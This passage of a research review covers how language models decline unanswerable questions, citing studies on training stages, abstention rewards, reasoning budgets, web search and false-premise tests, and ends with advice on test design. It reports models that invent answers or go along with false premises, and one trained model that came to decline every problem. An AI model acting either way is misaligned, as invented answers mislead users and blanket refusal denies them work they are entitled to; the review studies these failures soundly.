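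Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) later tracked the effect through a full training process in *AbstentionBench*. They tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The stages were, in order, fine-tuning on example replies, training on people's preferences between replies, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The first two stages generally made the model decline more unanswerable questions, except those with missing context, which it declined much less often after the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such questions, which would fit Kang's account.

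The last training stage made the model worse at declining. This would be expected if that stage rewarded only right answers, since a refusal would then earn the same reward as a wrong answer.

### Training models to decline

An obvious remedy is to give refusals a reward between those for right and wrong answers. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that this often goes wrong. If a right answer earns 1, a refusal earns $c$ and a wrong answer earns 0, ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes

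$$p_{\text{right}} + c \, p_{\text{declined}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of that outcome. The adjustments to the model become smaller as one outcome becomes nearly certain. A model that has started to decline almost everything therefore gets very little push to try again. In a maze task with a safe exit, one standard method always took the exit when $c$ was 0.3 or more, and almost never took it when $c$ was 0.1. A small language model trained on mathematics with $c = 0.4$ ended up declining every training problem.

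Arora and colleagues maximize a different quantity:

$$(1-c)\log p_{\text{right}} + c\log(1 - p_{\text{wrong}})$$

The first logarithm falls without limit as correct answers become rarer, so training still strongly pushes a model that declines everything to solve problems. One model was trained with five values of $c$, each paired with a matching instruction, from "always attempt an answer" to a warning against guessing.

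On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, the warning cut the 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model never declined under the boldest instruction, it solved about 21% of the problems under that instruction, and about 18% under the most cautious one, where it declined 73%. Declining that many at random would have lowered its success rate by about 15 points, so the model was choosing well which problems to decline. It also solved more problems at a given error rate than a model trained to state its confidence and decline below a threshold, which is better evidence than a lower error rate alone that it had improved at telling which problems it could solve.

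It is less clear whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar facts. A failed attempt at a mathematics problem leaves clues, such as a contradiction or a missing technique, and the trained model often mentioned them before declining. A model that invents a birthday may find no such clue. Arora and colleagues tested the model on AbstentionBench, where its average F1 score for declining rose from 0.472 at $c = 0.2$ to 0.677 at $c = 0.8$. Refusing more often, regardless of the question, could produce a similar rise, since a model that declines everything scores 0.667 on a dataset where half the questions are unanswerable. Separate refusal rates for answerable and unanswerable questions, or the Refusal Index, would be more informative.

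Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train models to express doubt instead of declining. The model writes several sentences and gives a confidence score for each. The training compares these scores with the consistency of the model's repeated answers, as Yona's faithfulness score does. The model also predicts what share of its scores will match. If its prediction is $F_{\text{pred}}$ and the actual share is $F_{\text{actual}}$, its self-judgment earns

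$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

When a reply's confidence scores are more faithful than average, the training reinforces it more strongly the higher its $Z$. If a model expects 95% of its scores to match and 75% do, $Z$ is 0.96. Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning without a loss of accuracy. A faithfulness target can't detect consistent errors, but the reward also includes terms for accuracy and for agreement between confidence and correctness, which should reduce this problem.

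### Thinking past the doubt

Reasoning helps models recall facts they have stored, but it can make them worse at declining. AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or leave out necessary information. Kirichenko and colleagues used it to compare two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models declined 24% fewer of the unanswerable questions, even in mathematics and science.

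When the limit on thinking in one reasoning model, s1.1, was raised from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems rose. But it declined no more of the unanswerable ones, and on one dataset it declined fewer. The model often expressed doubt while thinking and then gave a definite answer. In one example, it invented missing information it needed to solve the problem.

These results don't establish that thinking has the same effect on unfamiliar queries. Most AbstentionBench questions are unanswerable for everyone, whereas an unfamiliar query may have an answer that the model never learned. The closest match is a set of questions whose answers had changed since the models' cutoffs, where models with higher accuracy on answerable questions tended to decline less often. OpenAI's o1 also gave mixed results when Kirichenko and colleagues changed its reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Why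 language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates less, especially when it reasons. In PhantomBench, GPT-OSS-20B invented fewer answers at medium effort than at low, although it left many unfinished.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined models' reasoning to find out why they answer unanswerable questions. They gave five open-weight models mathematics problems with missing or contradictory conditions and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem had no solution. The models did so for only 17% to 54% of the problems. For the rest, they either invented an answer or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

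When the researchers interrupted runs that would have gone on too long and asked for an answer, more than half of those runs produced a correct refusal at some point. The models could often also explain what was wrong with a problem, but the researchers had already revealed that it was unanswerable by asking them to explain why. Probes are better evidence because they involve no such hint. By the end of the models' thinking, most probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy.

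Liu and colleagues then used a probe to monitor the models' thinking and encourage a refusal when the problem appeared unanswerable. The table shows the results for the weakest and strongest of the five models.

| Model | Unanswerable problems declined | With monitoring | Answerable problems solved | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

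A general increase in refusals would have eliminated far more correct answers. The models had evidence they didn't use, much like the Bielik models that could detect an invented athlete but wrote a biography anyway. The evidence is of a different kind, though, because a model can find a missing condition by reading the problem carefully, but it can't determine that way whether a real person's birthday was in its training data.

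### Questions with a false premise

The question "How many eggs do tigers lay?" has a false premise that a good answer must reject. A model can do this using the fact that tigers are mammals. A question about when scientists discovered "entermolecule chemistry" also has a false premise, but nothing the model has learned contradicts it. To decline, the model has to detect that the term is unfamiliar. PhantomBench found that models treated an invented term as real more often when asked what it meant than when asked whether it existed.

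A test of nonsense questions can therefore measure both whether a model has enough knowledge of a subject to recognize that a question makes no sense and whether it will contradict the user. If a model gives a number when asked how many eggs a tiger lays, the tester can ask directly whether tigers lay eggs. A model that answers no has the knowledge and was going along with the first question. A direct question about an invented term offers a similar check, although a correct "no" may come from unfamiliarity with the term rather than knowledge of the subject.

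### When search helps and when it misleads

Web search lets a model look up what it never learned, but it also gives the model more material from which to build a wrong answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. In most tests, the models searched a copy of Wikipedia. The table gives average percentages.

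| Type of question | Answerable version, right without search | Right with search | Unanswerable version, declined without search | Declined with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 41 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| False premise | 51 | 65 | 70 | 61 |
| Missing context | 74 | 81 | 28 | 22 |

Xie and colleagues report that search improved accuracy by 24.0% and reduced correct refusals of unanswerable questions by 12.8%, relative changes equal to about 13 and 7 percentage points. Most of the drop in refusals comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose correct refusal rate fell by more than half. Across the other eight models, that rate fell by only about 2.5 points, while accuracy still rose by nearly 13.

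The harm from searching depends on what the search finds. When all the relevant evidence suggested that a question had no answer, the models declined 89% to 99% of the time. When it all seemed to support an answer, they declined only 16% to 20% of the time. Documents suggesting that a question had no answer made up 13% to 22% of the results for unanswerable questions, since people seldom write down that something is unknown. The questions weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

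A search for an invented term will likely return a page about something with a similar name. A model that can't distinguish the two may describe the wrong thing and cite that page. Kalai and colleagues add that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

Beyond a certain point, more searching and reasoning barely improved o4-mini's accuracy, and its correct refusals fell. When Xie and colleagues raised the model's search limit from 0 to 19, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, but its correct refusals kept declining. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy only from 74.1% to 74.6% and reduced correct refusals from 46.6% to 45.4%, while nearly tripling the cost of each correct response.

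Instructions about declining can offset some of these effects. When Xie and colleagues told six search-equipped models that they could decline, the share of unanswerable questions they declined rose from 50% to 60%, while their accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of appropriate refusals raised the share to 63%, but accuracy fell slightly more. Kirichenko and colleagues also got more refusals with a prompt that described when to abstain, and the refusals remained about as accurate. The effect can be much larger, as it was for Llama 3 8B in Know2Guess.

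Earlier questions in a conversation can influence whether a model answers or declines, much as an instruction would. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini the same final question after up to eight others. The model became less likely to decline an unanswerable final question when the earlier ones were answerable, whereas its refusal rate held steady or rose slightly when they were all unanswerable. The results of a test that asks all its questions in one conversation therefore depend partly on their order.

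### What to hold fixed and what to vary

Asking each question in a new conversation, with the same instructions every time, is the safest starting point. The tester should state in the instructions whether the model may decline, and publish them word for word. Questions about invented and real items need matching wording.

From there, the tester can change one condition at a time and ask the same questions again:

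- **Wording.** Ask whether the thing exists, then ask for a detail that assumes it does. A model that denies the thing in reply to the first question but describes it in reply to the second is going along with the premise.
- **Instructions.** State no penalty for a wrong answer, then penalties of one, three and nine points. A model with good judgment will decline more as the penalty rises, and will give up its least reliable answers first.
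- **Thinking.** Use at least two budgets and report how many answers the model finished at each. Otherwise, a model that runs out of tokens on hard questions may appear to have become more careful.
- **Tools.** Turn search off to test what the model has stored. Turn it on to test the product that people use, and save the search results.

Changing one condition at a time will miss some combinations. For example, thinking might help a model recall facts when search is off but lead it to look for support for a false premise when search is on. Four conditions with two settings each give 16 combinations, so a test with 500 questions needs 8,000 replies. If that costs too much, the tester can run all the combinations on a smaller random sample of questions, then use the full set only for conditions whose effects interact.
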